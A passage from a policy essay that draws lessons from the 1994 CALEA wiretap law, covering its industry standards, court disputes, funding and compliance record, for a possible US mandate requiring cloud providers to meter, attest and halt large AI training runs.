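Providers can already stop a customer's work by cancelling the account's access, taking back the machines and, if necessary, disconnecting them or switching them off. Heim and colleagues describe this as highly feasible and widely used. Afterwards, the provider can confirm that the machines are idle or doing something else. These steps add almost nothing to the cost of normal operation.

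However, suspension doesn't destroy the model. A customer with a recent checkpoint stored elsewhere can resume on another provider's chips, so several companies may need to halt the work at once. The checkpoint also limits the damage from a mistaken halt, since the customer loses only the work done since the last save. Idle time can still be expensive, since 25,000 chips at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour cost $1.2 million a day.

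Suspending an account to stop a suspicious job could also shut down a chatbot that the same account serves to millions of people. Heim and colleagues found that providers could not pick out and stop a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. A practical mandate could require large customers to keep separate accounts or clusters for training and for public services, so that stopping one would leave the other running.

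Slowing a job might be enough while someone investigates. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest grouping chips into pods, with fast connections within each pod and slow ones between pods. Each pod could run smaller jobs, but combining many pods for a large training run would be difficult. An adjustable version would cap the number of connected chips or the total speed of their connections. A provider could probably impose a rough cap with its existing network controls, though developers are getting better at training over slow connections.

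Some researchers want to build the control into the chip, which would also cover developers that own their data centers. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of tiny security blocks through each chip to stop it from working without a valid license. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Time is a bigger obstacle than space. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. A flaw in the blocks could also shut down lawful work.

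For the next several years, then, a provider required to be able to halt a job would in practice do so by suspending the customer's account. The law would also have to specify who may order a halt.

### Readiness in 1994 and now

Police had been tapping telephones for decades when Congress passed CALEA, so the requirements for a successful intercept were well understood. Agents had to be able to hear the suspect and read the numbers dialed. Engineers only had to get the same result from new switches, and even that took nearly eight years.

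Among the compute capabilities, only account suspension and basic chip attestation are comparably established. Ansari also rates workload classification as deployable now where customers cooperate. That rating is fair for managing a data center, but an oversight rule has to work on customers who don't cooperate, and for them classification is still a prototype. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that no published study had measured false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. By late November several studies had done so, but those that used outside power sensors relied on a single chip or on simulated data.

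A mandate passed today could reasonably require providers to suspend an account within a set time, support attestation on chips that offer it, and keep the sensor readings that a classifier would need. Requiring a set accuracy in detecting training, or a replayable record of every large run, would force providers to complete unfinished research. Congress would do better to fund trials on clusters with thousands of chips before imposing those requirements.

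CALEA's engineers also had the advantage that failed wiretaps tended to be noticeable. Agents with a valid order got silence or missing digits, and the FBI was able to collect 183 examples. A classifier that misses violations can produce the same results as it would if every customer had obeyed the law. Kimpson therefore recommends running known training jobs on the monitored chips, including jobs that closely resemble the approved work, to check whether the monitor detects them. A compute law would need to require such tests regularly, because a monitor can pass an easy test and still miss training that is better hidden.

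## Industry standards as a safe harbor and the dispute over the J-Standard

CALEA lists the results that carriers' equipment must achieve, but not the signals, formats or connections it should use. Section 107 lets the telephone industry settle those details first and gives everyone else a right to object. The industry's first attempt led to more than four years of argument. A compute mandate would need a similar level of detail, because two honest providers can currently calculate different compute totals for the same training run.

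### The rules of section 107

A safe harbor is a rule that treats a company as compliant if it follows a recognized standard. Under section 107 of CALEA, a carrier meets the law's capability requirements if it follows a public technical standard from an industry association or standards organization. Equipment manufacturers and companies that supply network software get the same protection. A carrier can instead meet the requirements in its own way, but then it gives up the safe harbor.

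The Attorney General must consult the industry, telephone users and state utility commissions, but cannot veto the standard. The Act separately bars law enforcement from dictating the design of equipment. Once the industry adopts a standard, carriers can rely on it as a safe harbor without government approval, unless someone challenges it successfully.

Under the U.S. Code, carriers may keep introducing new services when no industry standard exists, but they must still comply with CALEA, so the industry can't avoid its obligations by declining to write a standard.

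If the industry produces no standard, or if a government agency "or any other person" thinks the standard is deficient, that agency or person can petition the FCC to write one. The FCC's requirements must then satisfy five criteria:

1. Meet the Act's capability requirements by cost-effective methods.
2. Protect the privacy and security of communications that the government has no authority to intercept.
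3. Minimize the cost to residential telephone customers.
4. Serve the national policy of encouraging new technologies and services.
5. Give carriers a reasonable time and reasonable conditions for the change, and define their duties in the meantime.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has generally waited for a petition before intervening in industry standards. In 2006 it concluded that intervening in standards for broadband and internet telephony would be premature because nobody had filed a petition.

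### Two ballots

A committee of the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), a trade group that also writes standards, began work in early 1995. In 1996, about 20 months after Congress passed the Act, the FBI gave the committee the Electronic Surveillance Interface. This document, which the industry had requested, described how police wanted to receive calls and call-identifying information.

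The committee had a draft by the spring of 1997. According to the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (1998), the committee put the draft to a ballot under American National Standards Institute rules, which let all participants vote. The law enforcement participants unanimously opposed the draft, and it failed. The FBI attached a long critique to its ballot. The critique centered on 11 missing capabilities, later reduced to nine, which became known as the punch list.

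The committee accepted some of the FBI's other suggestions but nothing from the punch list. It then held a second ballot under TIA's own rules, which limited voting to members. No police agency was a member, so only companies voted, and they approved the draft unanimously. TIA and a partner organization announced the J-Standard on December 5, 1997, as an interim standard valid for three years.

Each side blamed the other. An industry witness told Congress in 1997 that the process had "not been well managed by the FBI" and that the draft was true to the letter and spirit of the law. But the industry got its standard approved by changing who could vote, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence that the draft met the Act's requirements.

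### Too little and too much

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, filed the first petition against the finished standard on March 26, 1998, seven months before the compliance date set by the U.S. Congress. CDT wanted to remove two features. One gave police the location of the antenna a cell phone used at the start and end of a call. The other covered packet data, which travels in small pieces that each carry an address and part of the message. CDT argued that police could end up with the message when they had authority to collect only the address.

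The next day, the Justice Department and the FBI petitioned to add the nine punch-list items to the standard. TIA then asked the FCC to decide whether the standard required too much or too little.

The petitioners also disagreed about who should write any corrections. Three civil liberties groups (EPIC, EFF and ACLU, 1998) wanted the FCC to set the standards itself. The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA, 1998) argued that the FCC should not prescribe specific changes by rule. The FCC ruled on the 11 disputed capabilities and let TIA's committee write the revisions. The civil liberties groups complained that this protected the rest of the standard from public scrutiny. The FCC answered that nobody had identified a deficiency in the rest.

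The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999) kept antenna location and packet data in the standard and approved six of the nine punch-list items, two of them only in part.

| Punch-list item | What agents would receive | FCC in 1999 | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference-call content | Conversations on conference calls the suspect set up, including people on hold | Approved in part | Required |
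| Hold, join and drop messages | Notice of who is active on a conference call | Approved | Court vacated, FCC restored |
| Suspect's signals | Notice that the suspect used a feature such as call forwarding | Approved | Court vacated, FCC restored |
| Network signals | Notice that a line rang, was busy or had a message waiting | Approved | Court vacated, FCC restored |
| Timing information | Data for matching call-identifying information to the right call | Approved in part | Required |
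| Surveillance status | Confirmation that the tap still works and is on the right person | Rejected | Not required |
| Continuity tone | A signal if the line carrying the intercept fails | Rejected | Not required |
| Feature status | Notice that the suspect's calling features have changed | Rejected | Not required |
| Dialed digits | Digits pressed after a call connects | Approved | Court vacated, FCC restored |

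The order also dealt with the definition of "reasonably available" call-identifying information, which affected the whole standard. CALEA doesn't define the term. Under the J-Standard, information was reasonably available to a carrier if it was present at an intercept access point, where the carrier picks up data for the police, and was there for processing the call. The Justice Department and the FBI objected that carriers could limit what was available by choosing where to put these points. A cellular industry group replied that doing this would violate the standard. The FCC replaced the condition about processing the call with a requirement that the carrier be able to supply the information without unduly burdensome changes to its network.

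### United States Telecom Association v. FCC

Industry associations and civil liberties groups challenged the order in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. On August 15, 2000, the court vacated four of the punch-list items and upheld the requirements on antenna location and packet data.

The main dispute was over what counts as call-identifying information. The Act defines it as data identifying the "origin, direction, destination, or termination" of a communication. The J-Standard took each of these words to mean a telephone number. The FCC read them much more broadly, so that a busy signal could identify a termination and putting someone on hold could create a "temporary origin." Judge Tatel, writing for the court, found the Act ambiguous and didn't rule out the FCC's reading. But the FCC had never explained that reading or said what was wrong with the industry's definitions. Congress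 had given the industry "the first crack" at the standard, and Tatel thought that letting the FCC rewrite it without first finding a deficiency would weaken the industry's role.

The FCC also handled cost poorly. Five suppliers expected to earn $916 million from the core standard, and the punch list would add $414 million, an increase of more than 45 percent. The FCC called the extra costs "not so exorbitant" without comparing them with the cost of other ways to get the same information or estimating the effect on telephone bills. When a judge asked at the hearing whether an increase of 90 percent would have been too much, the FCC's lawyer replied, "I suppose it is a line-drawing exercise."

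The court upheld the antenna location requirement because the FCC had given reasons for it. The Act's ban on disclosing location under a pen register order alone would make little sense if call-identifying information never included location. Police had also usually been able to find a wired telephone's location from its number. The FCC had refused a New York Police Department request to pinpoint a phone throughout a call by comparing signals from several antennas.

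The carriers said they couldn't separate addresses from messages in packet data, but the FBI said it could. The FCC had temporarily left the feature in place and asked TIA to study the problem. Tatel accepted this and added that CALEA never requires a carrier to hand over messages without proper legal authority.

The industry's acceptance of these two features also helped the FCC, whose poor cost analysis didn't count against them because they were already in the J-Standard. An industry committee can therefore weaken customers' privacy as well as protect it, since a feature it concedes is harder for anyone else to remove.

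The FCC's *Order on Remand* (2002) responded to the ruling that April by restoring all four items, with revised reasoning. The FCC now specified that a call's origin or termination could be a person or a place, including the switch where a call was on hold. It found no satisfactory alternative for any of the items. It estimated that, even if carriers passed on the full cost, the one-time charge would be about $1.45 per wireless subscriber and $1.20 per household with a wired telephone. That estimate used the manufacturers' expected revenue, which didn't include all the carriers' costs.

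The companies had urged the FCC to defer to the engineers who wrote the J-Standard. The Justice Department answered that engineers know how to carry out a legal requirement but have no special expertise in what the law requires. The FCC declined to defer, reasoning that Congress had given it the job of resolving such disagreements. Both arguments seem right. Knowing how switches work would not settle whether a busy signal "identifies" the end of a call, because that depends on what the Act means.

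### Digits dialed after the call connects

The hardest item concerned the digits a person presses after a call connects. Suppose a suspect calls a long-distance company's toll-free number and enters a friend's number, then later calls a bank and enters an account number. Both sets of digits travel as tones on the same channel as speech. The local telephone company doesn't need to interpret these digits because it has already connected the call.

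Police can collect the friend's number with a pen register order, but the account number is part of the content of the call, which normally requires a wiretap warrant. The FCC found no technology that could separate the two. What agents received therefore depended on who decoded the tones:

| Who decodes the tones | What agents receive | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Local carrier | All the digits but no speech | Includes account numbers and passwords |
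| Police | The whole audio channel | Includes the conversation |
| Long-distance carrier | The numbers it used to connect calls | Police need to serve a separate order, and the data arrives late |

AT&T preferred to have the police do the decoding. They would need only a limited number of decoders, while carriers might have to modify switches across the country. AT&T cited an FBI estimate of up to $20 million a year for police decoding and argued that the industry's costs would be far higher.

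In 1999 the FCC assigned the job to the local carriers, though it admitted concern about bank account numbers. The agency's lawyer told the court that it had addressed privacy "with a little bit of hand wringing and worrying." Tatel did not consider this an explanation.

The FCC reached the same result in 2002 but gave better reasons. According to the Federal Register (2002), it rejected police decoding because agents would always get the entire conversation, whatever their order allowed. It rejected the long-distance option because CALEA requires carriers to supply call-identifying information during the call or immediately afterwards. It left the courts to decide whether a pen register order was enough to obtain the digits, and it required carriers to be able to turn the feature off.

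That switch had only two settings, however, so a judge could let agents have both the friend's number and the account number, or neither. The FCC had left the legal question open, but the equipment did not allow the most sensible answer, which was to give agents only the friend's number.

### The packet standard and the FBI's one vote

TIA began work on J-STD-025-B, a standard for intercepting wireless broadband data, in October 2001. The FBI took part at first but withdrew in February 2003. FBI officials told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that the bureau's opinion counted as only one vote and that the group had rejected its contributions several times. Some carriers upgraded their systems to the new standard despite the FBI's objections because it was the only official one for packet data.

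The FBI had to explain why police needed each feature, and it thought the industry should instead have to explain why a feature wasn't feasible. In May 2007 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration petitioned against J-STD-025-B. According to the FCC's *Pleading Cycle Extended in the Matter of Petition for Expedited Rulemaking* (2007), they wanted reports of packet activity, more precise locations, time stamps, and requirements for security and reliability. The FCC gave the parties until late September to finish filing comments, nearly six years after work on the standard began.

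### Does industry drafting delay and dilute?

The argument for letting industry draft the standard is that carriers and manufacturers know their networks and will write a standard they can build. The J-Standard's record partly supports this. The petitions disputed only 11 capabilities, and the rest of the standard went ahead. Carriers also had good reason to resist some of the FBI's nine demands, since the FCC rejected three of them.

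The argument against using industry standards as a safe harbor is that companies write the rules they will have to pay to follow. The FCC concluded that the J-Standard had left out six capabilities that the Act required at least in part. The Inspector General's office said the slow development of standards was the primary reason carriers had not finished the work on wired telephone equipment by 2006.

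But the industry wasn't solely to blame for the delay. Some carriers complained that the police were slow to define what they needed, and one said that the FBI seemed to oppose any standard until it got everything on its list. Carriers would probably have missed the deadline even if nobody had petitioned, because the J-Standard appeared a little over three years into a four-year compliance period, and one carrier estimated that the software took 18 to 24 months to develop.

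The Act's vague wording was probably the biggest source of delay. Congress didn't define "origin" or "reasonably available," so whoever wrote the first standard had to decide how much information police would get. If the FBI had written it, the carriers would probably have sued over the same words. A compute law could avoid some of this delay by defining its main terms. Clear definitions matter more now because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law as they did in 2000.

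Carriers also said manufacturers had given them faulty interception software that they had to fix at significant expense, and they wanted a federal facility to test it first. The FBI was unsure whether it could legally take part in tests that involved real customers' calls. Compute meters would be easier to test, because a laboratory could run its own training jobs on rented chips without using anyone's private data.

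### Who could write a compute standard

The obvious American candidate is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. NIST wrote the widely used definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS). In 2015 it published a demonstration of a cloud system that used protected hardware to keep customers' work on servers in approved locations, although the system relied on an administrator to record each server's location correctly. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, works with developers to test models. The center's draft guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models is mainly for developers, so metering data centers would be new work for it.

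The European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the EU's AI Act. These work much like CALEA's safe harbor, because a company that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The presumption begins only after the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own specifications without waiting for a petition. It may need to, because the two organizations missed their original 2025 deadline. Their drafts mostly concern AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, rather than compute providers.

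The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for developers of general-purpose models are the closest thing to a draft standard for measuring compute. They describe how to estimate training compute from either the hardware used or the model's design. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, had published its own advice on measuring training compute in 2024. Compute providers generally don't know the designs of their customers' models, so a standard for them would have to rely much more on the hardware method.

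Industry groups already have standards for some of what compute oversight would require. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules, published a general design for remote attestation in 2023. Companies in the Open Compute Project, a group that shares data-center hardware designs, support Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks startup software and protects the chip's secret keys. The Telecommunications Industry Association has published a white paper on gaps in cloud-computing standards. These groups could specify how a chip proves its identity or how providers format their records, but this wouldn't settle which records providers must keep.

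NIST should probably lead the drafting of the standard, with cloud companies, chipmakers, AI developers, security researchers and civil liberties groups taking part. A committee of companies alone would have a worse conflict of interest than TIA's did. Google rents out compute, designs chips and trains its own models, so it would be helping to write rules for itself in three roles. Nvidia would also have a conflict, because a standard that relied on features only its chips had could strengthen its hold on the market.

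### Questions to keep away from the committee

A standards committee could reasonably choose each chip's rated speed, the format of usage records, the method for calibrating power sensors, and the messages used in attestation. These choices require expertise, and mistakes are fairly easy to correct.

The definition of a training run is much more political. Suppose a law requires reports above 10²⁶ operations, and a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ for initial training and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The provider must report the run if the standard counts both stages, which total 1.2 × 10²⁶, but not if it counts only the first. A committee could make that choice in one line of a technical appendix, much as the J-Standard limited the word "origin" to a telephone number.

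Congress, or a regulator following its instructions, should also decide which companies to cover, what information providers may collect, how long they may keep it, who can see it, and what evidence justifies stopping a job. Engineers can measure a classifier's false-alarm rate, but they have no special authority to decide how many innocent customers an inspector should investigate to find one violation.

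A compute law should also make its safe harbor more conditional than CALEA's. A regulator could approve a standard before companies rely on it, publish a simple default in case the standards committee is late, and reopen the standard without waiting for a petition. The default could be as basic as chip-hours multiplied by an assumed chip speed. Providers that wanted a more accurate method would then have a reason to finish writing one.

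Providers should also lose the safe harbor if their meters fail regular tests. Two of the items the FCC rejected, surveillance status and the continuity tone, would have alerted agents when an intercept failed. A compute standard needs an equivalent even more, because a broken meter is harder to notice than a failed wiretap.

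## Who pays for the capability and how long providers get

Carriers needed money and time to build what the J-Standard required. Congress split the cost between the government and carriers according to the age of the equipment, and gave carriers four years to comply. The government eventually spent about $450 million, mostly on software, and some carriers asked for extensions that would have given them nearly twelve years.

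### The January 1, 1995 line

Under section 109 of CALEA, who pays depends first on whether the carrier installed the equipment by January 1, 1995, about ten weeks after the Act became law.

| | Installed by January 1, 1995 | Installed later |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The government, if it agrees to | The carrier, unless compliance is not "reasonably achievable" |
| What happens if the government won't pay | The equipment counts as compliant until the carrier replaces it or makes a major upgrade | The equipment counts as compliant only if the FCC has found that compliance is not reasonably achievable |

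Suppose a carrier bought a switch in 1992 and asked the government to pay for upgrading it. If the government declined, the law deemed the switch compliant, even if police couldn't use it for a CALEA wiretap. If the carrier replaced the switch in 1999, it had to pay for wiretap capability in the new one.

The cutoff date spared carriers from paying to comply with a rule they couldn't have foreseen when they bought their equipment. It also came so soon after the Act that they had little time to rush in exempt equipment. But industry groups disputed the meaning of "installed or deployed", suing in 1998 and losing in 2000. In October 2001 the FBI was still consulting the public on what "replaced" and "significantly upgraded" meant.

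### The "reasonably achievable" test

For newer equipment, a carrier or any other interested person can ask the FCC to rule that compliance is not reasonably achievable. The FCC has a year to decide whether it would impose "significant difficulty or expense" on the carrier or its customers. The U.S. Congress listed eleven factors for it to consider, which cover:

- public safety and national security
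- the privacy and security of communications that the government has no authority to intercept
- cost, including household telephone rates, the effect on the equipment and its operation, the carrier's finances, and whether a cheaper method would work
- competition and the introduction of new technology
- how much of the design work the carrier had begun before 1995
- anything else the FCC thinks appropriate

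A carrier that wins such a case gets only the right to ask the Justice Department to pay the extra cost. If the department refuses, the equipment counts as compliant. As of March 2006, the FCC had never granted this relief, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

### Capacity notices

A separate rule covers the number of taps a network must be able to handle at once. The Attorney General had to publish two estimates within a year: the number of simultaneous taps police would need in October 1998, and the maximum they might need later. Carriers had until October 1998, or three years from publication if that was later, to handle the first number and be able to expand to the second.

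A carrier that lacked the capacity had 180 days to report it. The carrier counted as complying with the notice, whatever the age of its equipment, until the government agreed to reimburse it. Insufficient capacity had been the most common complaint among the FBI's 183 cases, yet a decade later the FBI had not estimated what the extra capacity would cost, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004). That report was the first of three audits that show how the funding worked in practice.

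### Where the $450 million went

Before the Act passed, the industry expected compliance to cost $3 billion to $5 billion, and the FBI's director expected $500 million to $1 billion. Neither side had done a formal engineering analysis. Congress authorized $500 million as a compromise.

The FBI spent most of the CALEA money on software licenses because it expected buying from the manufacturers in bulk to be cheaper than reimbursing each carrier. The manufacturers asked for $734 million and settled for about $447 million. By 2002 the FBI had paid or committed $170 million to Lucent, $102 million to Nortel, $55 million to Motorola, $40 million to Siemens and $30 million to AG Communications, according to the Justice Department's Inspector General. It later spent another $50 million on software that delivered intercepts over ordinary telephone lines.

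Carriers could use the licensed software free of charge, even on equipment newer than 1995, so the government paid part of a cost that the Act had assigned to carriers. The bulk purchase was probably still a good idea, because these manufacturers supplied over 90 percent of the country's equipment lines. But the manufacturers refused to disclose enough about their costs for the auditors to judge whether the price was fair.

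Once a carrier had a software license, it still had to install and activate the software, train its staff and sometimes add hardware, and only about $50 million remained in the fund to help with that. In 2003 the FBI began negotiating with four carriers over their older switches. One asked for $170 million. The FBI considered this "completely unjustified," and it was more than three times what the fund had left, so the talks stopped.

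Verizon and BellSouth together settled for $4.5 million, or roughly $2,500 per switch. Two other wireline carriers told the auditors that compliance had cost them nearly $24,000 and over $33,000 per switch. The auditors didn't check those figures, and the networks differed, but the tenfold gap suggests that governments have trouble recognizing a fair price when only the companies know their costs.

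Congress took back more than $40 million in 2007, and by the end of that year the fund held $5,037, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008). The FBI told the auditors that Qwest and SBC, which had also been negotiating for payment, upgraded without being paid.

### How many switches worked

After a decade, the FBI estimated that only 10 to 20 percent of wireline switches, which serve landline telephones, had working CALEA software. In 2004, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General described this figure in two ways, in some passages as a share of all wireline switches and in another as the share of installed software that carriers had activated. The FBI counted 14,677 wireline switches, and 6,127 of them had the software installed.

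working share = share with software installed × share of those activated

On the second basis, the result is 10 to 20 percent of 42 percent, or only about 4 to 8 percent of all wireline switches.

The auditors couldn't verify either version because the FBI had no count of activated switches and no rule required carriers to report how many of their switches worked. By 2006 the FBI was treating carriers that had stopped asking for extensions as compliant, but the FCC told the auditors that nobody knew how many carriers there were.

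The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General also asked five wireline carriers directly for its 2006 audit:

| Carrier | Older switches that complied | Newer switches that complied |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 1,900 | 300 of 300 |
| B | 634 of 634 | 113 of 113 |
| C | None listed | 270 of 270 |
| D | 989 of 1,311 | 380 of 380 |
| E | 1 of 290 | 222 of 222 |
| Total | 1,624 of 4,135 (39%) | 1,285 of 1,285 (100%) |

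These carriers' 2,909 compliant switches alone would be about 20 percent of the FBI's 2004 total, so the FBI's estimate may have been out of date or too low. The carriers had a reason to report full compliance on newer switches, since the law required it. But the gap in compliance between older and newer switches is so large that the 1995 cutoff probably explains much of it. Carriers that hadn't made all their older switches compliant said they were waiting for the FBI to pay.

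The FBI surveyed carriers in December 2005. The 258 that replied reported on 3,858 switches, about a fifth of the estimated national total. Nearly 40 percent of these switches, 1,530 in all, couldn't produce a compliant wiretap. Software was missing or inactive on only 320 of them. On the other 1,210, the software was running, but the carrier hadn't trained its staff to use it or otherwise made it available to police.

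### Extensions and the absence of lawsuits

The FCC can extend the deadline by up to two years at a time if the necessary technology isn't available, and the Act sets no limit on the number of extensions. Much of the early delay came from the J-Standard dispute. From 2000, the FBI supported extension requests from carriers that submitted a schedule and upgraded the switches that police used most.

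| Extension sought until | Carriers that applied | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | About 1,400 | 10,784 |
| June 2004 | 607 | 7,317 |
| June 2006 | About 400 | 1,287 |

The June 2002 deadline was therefore final only for carriers that didn't ask for more time. The FBI later complained that extensions let carriers stall, although it had proposed the arrangement. In April 2003 it withdrew its support for extensions for Verizon, BellSouth and SBC, saying they had refused to meet urgent police needs. This had little effect, because under the FCC's rules a carrier got a provisional extension just by filing a petition.

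CALEA lets the Attorney General sue a carrier that doesn't comply. A court can order the carrier to comply only if police have no reasonable alternative and the carrier could comply with available technology, or could have done so by acting in time. The carrier can be fined up to $10,000 a day, but only if it violates that order.

By March 2006 the FBI had not brought any enforcement suits. It said older equipment counted as compliant and extensions covered the rest. An industry representative argued that the Justice Department must never have found a case in which a carrier's failure deprived it of important evidence. Local police explained that they didn't seek orders they knew the carrier couldn't carry out, and one official said a court hearing would take three months when the tap was needed immediately.

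The FBI's explanation is legally convincing, but it also shows how badly the provisions worked together. Deemed compliance and the extensions left almost no one who could be sued.

### Did the delay harm investigations?

There is little evidence that the delay caused harm. In 2004 the FBI couldn't give auditors any data on wiretaps that had failed because of it. The FBI referred them to the minutes of a police technical forum, but these contained no significant mention of the problem. FBI staff said the problem had been raised at the forum but not recorded. Authorized wiretaps, excluding foreign-intelligence cases, rose from 1,058 in 1995 to 1,359 in 2002.

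The FBI later supplied 57 case examples. Twenty-three described failed intercepts, including 16 of push-to-talk (walkie-talkie-style) calls and three of internet calls. None described a problem with a landline. By 2004, 88 percent of authorized wiretaps involved portable devices, so the old switches that the government was supposed to pay for were becoming less important. The auditors advised the FBI to reconsider spending its last $45 million on them.

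Price was a more common complaint. Police paid about $250 for a traditional wiretap and about $2,200 for one with CALEA features. Of 641 agencies that conducted no electronic surveillance in 2004, most said they hadn't needed it, 146 said they couldn't afford it, and only eight said a carrier was unable to do it.

The delay may still have done harm, since nobody counted the orders that police never sought. Where the software worked, carriers could start a tap from a central office, often within a day, while police had previously sometimes waited weeks for data. But the government had spent $450 million without collecting the information it needed to tell whether the purchase was worthwhile.

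### The FCC's stricter terms for broadband

The Federal Communications Commission considered these problems when it set the terms for broadband and internet telephone companies in May 2006. It gave all of them until May 14, 2007, to comply. It rejected later deadlines for small companies and refused to wait for technical standards, again citing fair competition and the risk that criminals would switch networks.

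It also ruled that the Act allowed no extensions for equipment installed on or after October 25, 1998, which made most internet services ineligible for them. A company could still argue that compliance wasn't reasonably achievable, but it had to show that it had examined every possible solution and that each would cause significant difficulty or expense. The lack of an industry standard was not a sufficient reason. Each company had to file its own petition and pay a $5,200 fee, and filing no longer delayed the deadline.

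Companies had to pay for the capability themselves or recover the cost from their customers. They could charge police for carrying out a particular wiretap, but not for building the equipment. The FCC rejected a national surcharge because it would have given companies little reason to keep their costs down. It also required progress reports before the deadline and concluded that it could penalize a company for lacking the capability, even if no wiretap had failed.

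For small companies, the FCC endorsed outside compliance firms, which it called trusted third parties. Such a firm connects to the carrier's network and runs intercepts for it, but the carrier stays legally responsible. One internet telephone company told the auditors it would pay about $100,000 for setup, $14,000 to $15,000 a month, and $2,000 per intercept. The first year would cost up to about $280,000 before any intercepts. Two wireless carriers that built their own systems said they had spent about $14 million and $40 million.

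These terms were much harder to evade, although a deadline didn't guarantee that the systems would work well. From 2005 to 2007, the FBI tested systems at 12 companies that used newer technologies. The auditors reviewed 50 of the faults it found, and 26 of those would have given police incomplete data.

### Old chips and new chips

A compute law would also need a rule for existing equipment. A provider can keep better usage records or suspend an account without changing its chips. Attestation depends on hardware features, so older chips that lack them may have to be replaced. The law could therefore require better usage records and the ability to suspend accounts on all covered clusters, but require attestation only on chips installed after a certain date.

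How quickly a rule for new equipment takes effect depends on how fast the industry grows and replaces what it has. In the FBI's 2004 figures, 80 percent of wireline switches dated from before 1995, compared with only 15 percent of wireless switches. AI data centers are more like the cellular network, because companies are adding chips so quickly. If no one retired an old chip,

exempt share = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(years since the cutoff)

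If total capacity doubled every year, exempt chips would make up 12.5 percent of it after three years. If it grew by 30 percent a year, they would still make up 46 percent. Retiring exempt chips would reduce both figures. Large cloud companies generally write off servers over about five or six years, though they may keep AI chips for a longer or shorter time.

Even a small exempt share could leave a serious gap, because one exempt cluster of 100,000 chips would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Ending the exemption on a fixed date would be safer than ending it at the next "major upgrade," because operators constantly replace failed chips and update software, and lawyers could argue for years about which change counted.

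Deemed compliance would be risky for the same reason. If the government had to pay before a large cluster was covered, a budget cut by Congress would also suspend the mandate. The rule's advantage is that it forces the government to decide whether a capability is worth its price. A reasonable compromise would be to limit deemed compliance to hardware retrofits and make providers pay for records and account controls from the start. Where the government did pay, it could follow CALEA's rule of covering only the extra cost when a company also uses the feature for its own business, such as for billing.

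### Large clouds and small clouds

Early estimates of CALEA's cost ranged from $500 million to $5 billion, largely because nobody had yet decided what carriers had to build. Any total for compute providers will be similarly uncertain until a law specifies the capabilities. Estimates for single tools are more useful. For example, Avellar and Grunewald's figures for chip-location checks come to less than $14 million in the first year for a full system. That total excludes identity checks, usage meters and the staff to run them.

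The burden on a small cloud provider depends mainly on how much of the compliance cost is fixed. Suppose compliance costs every provider $5 million a year, and each rents out its chips 70 percent of the time at $2 per chip per hour. The cost and the price are illustrative.

| Chips | Yearly revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2,900 | $36 million | 14% |
| 29,000 | $356 million | 1.4% |
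| 100,000 | $1.2 billion | 0.4% |

The first two rows give the cluster sizes needed for runs of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A mandate that started at 29,000 chips would be a minor expense for the smallest company it covered, while one that started at 2,900 could take most of the smallest company's profit. A hyperscaler can spread the same cost over far more customers and cover it with a slight price increase, but a small cloud couldn't recover the cost through its prices without losing business. Legislators who want the lower threshold should expect to subsidize small clouds or see some of them sell to larger ones.

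An outside compliance firm could also help small cloud providers by building a meter, connecting it to dozens of them and charging each a monthly fee. The firm would learn a lot about the customers of competing companies, so it would need strict limits on what it could keep and share. Giving small providers money is probably better than giving them extra time, because a customer that wanted to avoid the meter could move to whichever providers had the latest deadline.

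CALEA's fine of $10,000 a day would be far too small to deter compute providers. It adds up to $3.65 million a year, which is less than the $5 million cost of complying in this example and about three days' rent for 25,000 chips at the same price. A fine set as a share of revenue would deter providers better and be fairer to small companies.

### How long is reasonable?

Manufacturers needed 18 to 24 months to develop CALEA software, and AI can change a great deal in that time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, an organization that tests AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. They found that the length of task a model could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks.

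number of doublings = development time ÷ doubling time

If the trend continued, the length of the tasks models can handle would double five to nearly seven times while the vendors worked, reaching roughly 30 to 100 times what it was when the work began. A meter could still be useful by then, since a chip-hour is the same however capable the model is. A classifier that recognizes today's training methods, or a compute threshold chosen for today's models, is more likely to be out of date.

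It therefore makes sense to set a separate deadline for each capability. Providers could reasonably have a few months to link billing records to verified customers and set up prompt account suspension, because they already have most of what they need. Requirements that depend on new hardware could start with the next generation of chips. The regulator should be able to update thresholds and classifiers without restarting the whole process. Providers should also have to demonstrate each capability in a test by its deadline, which CALEA never required of carriers.

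Better AI coding tools might also shorten the development work, since METR found rapid progress on software tasks, but they would do little to settle disputes over requirements and payment. CALEA's vendors needed two years at most, while carriers took far longer to comply, and such disputes took up much of the extra time.

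## Limits on dictating design and the exception for encryption

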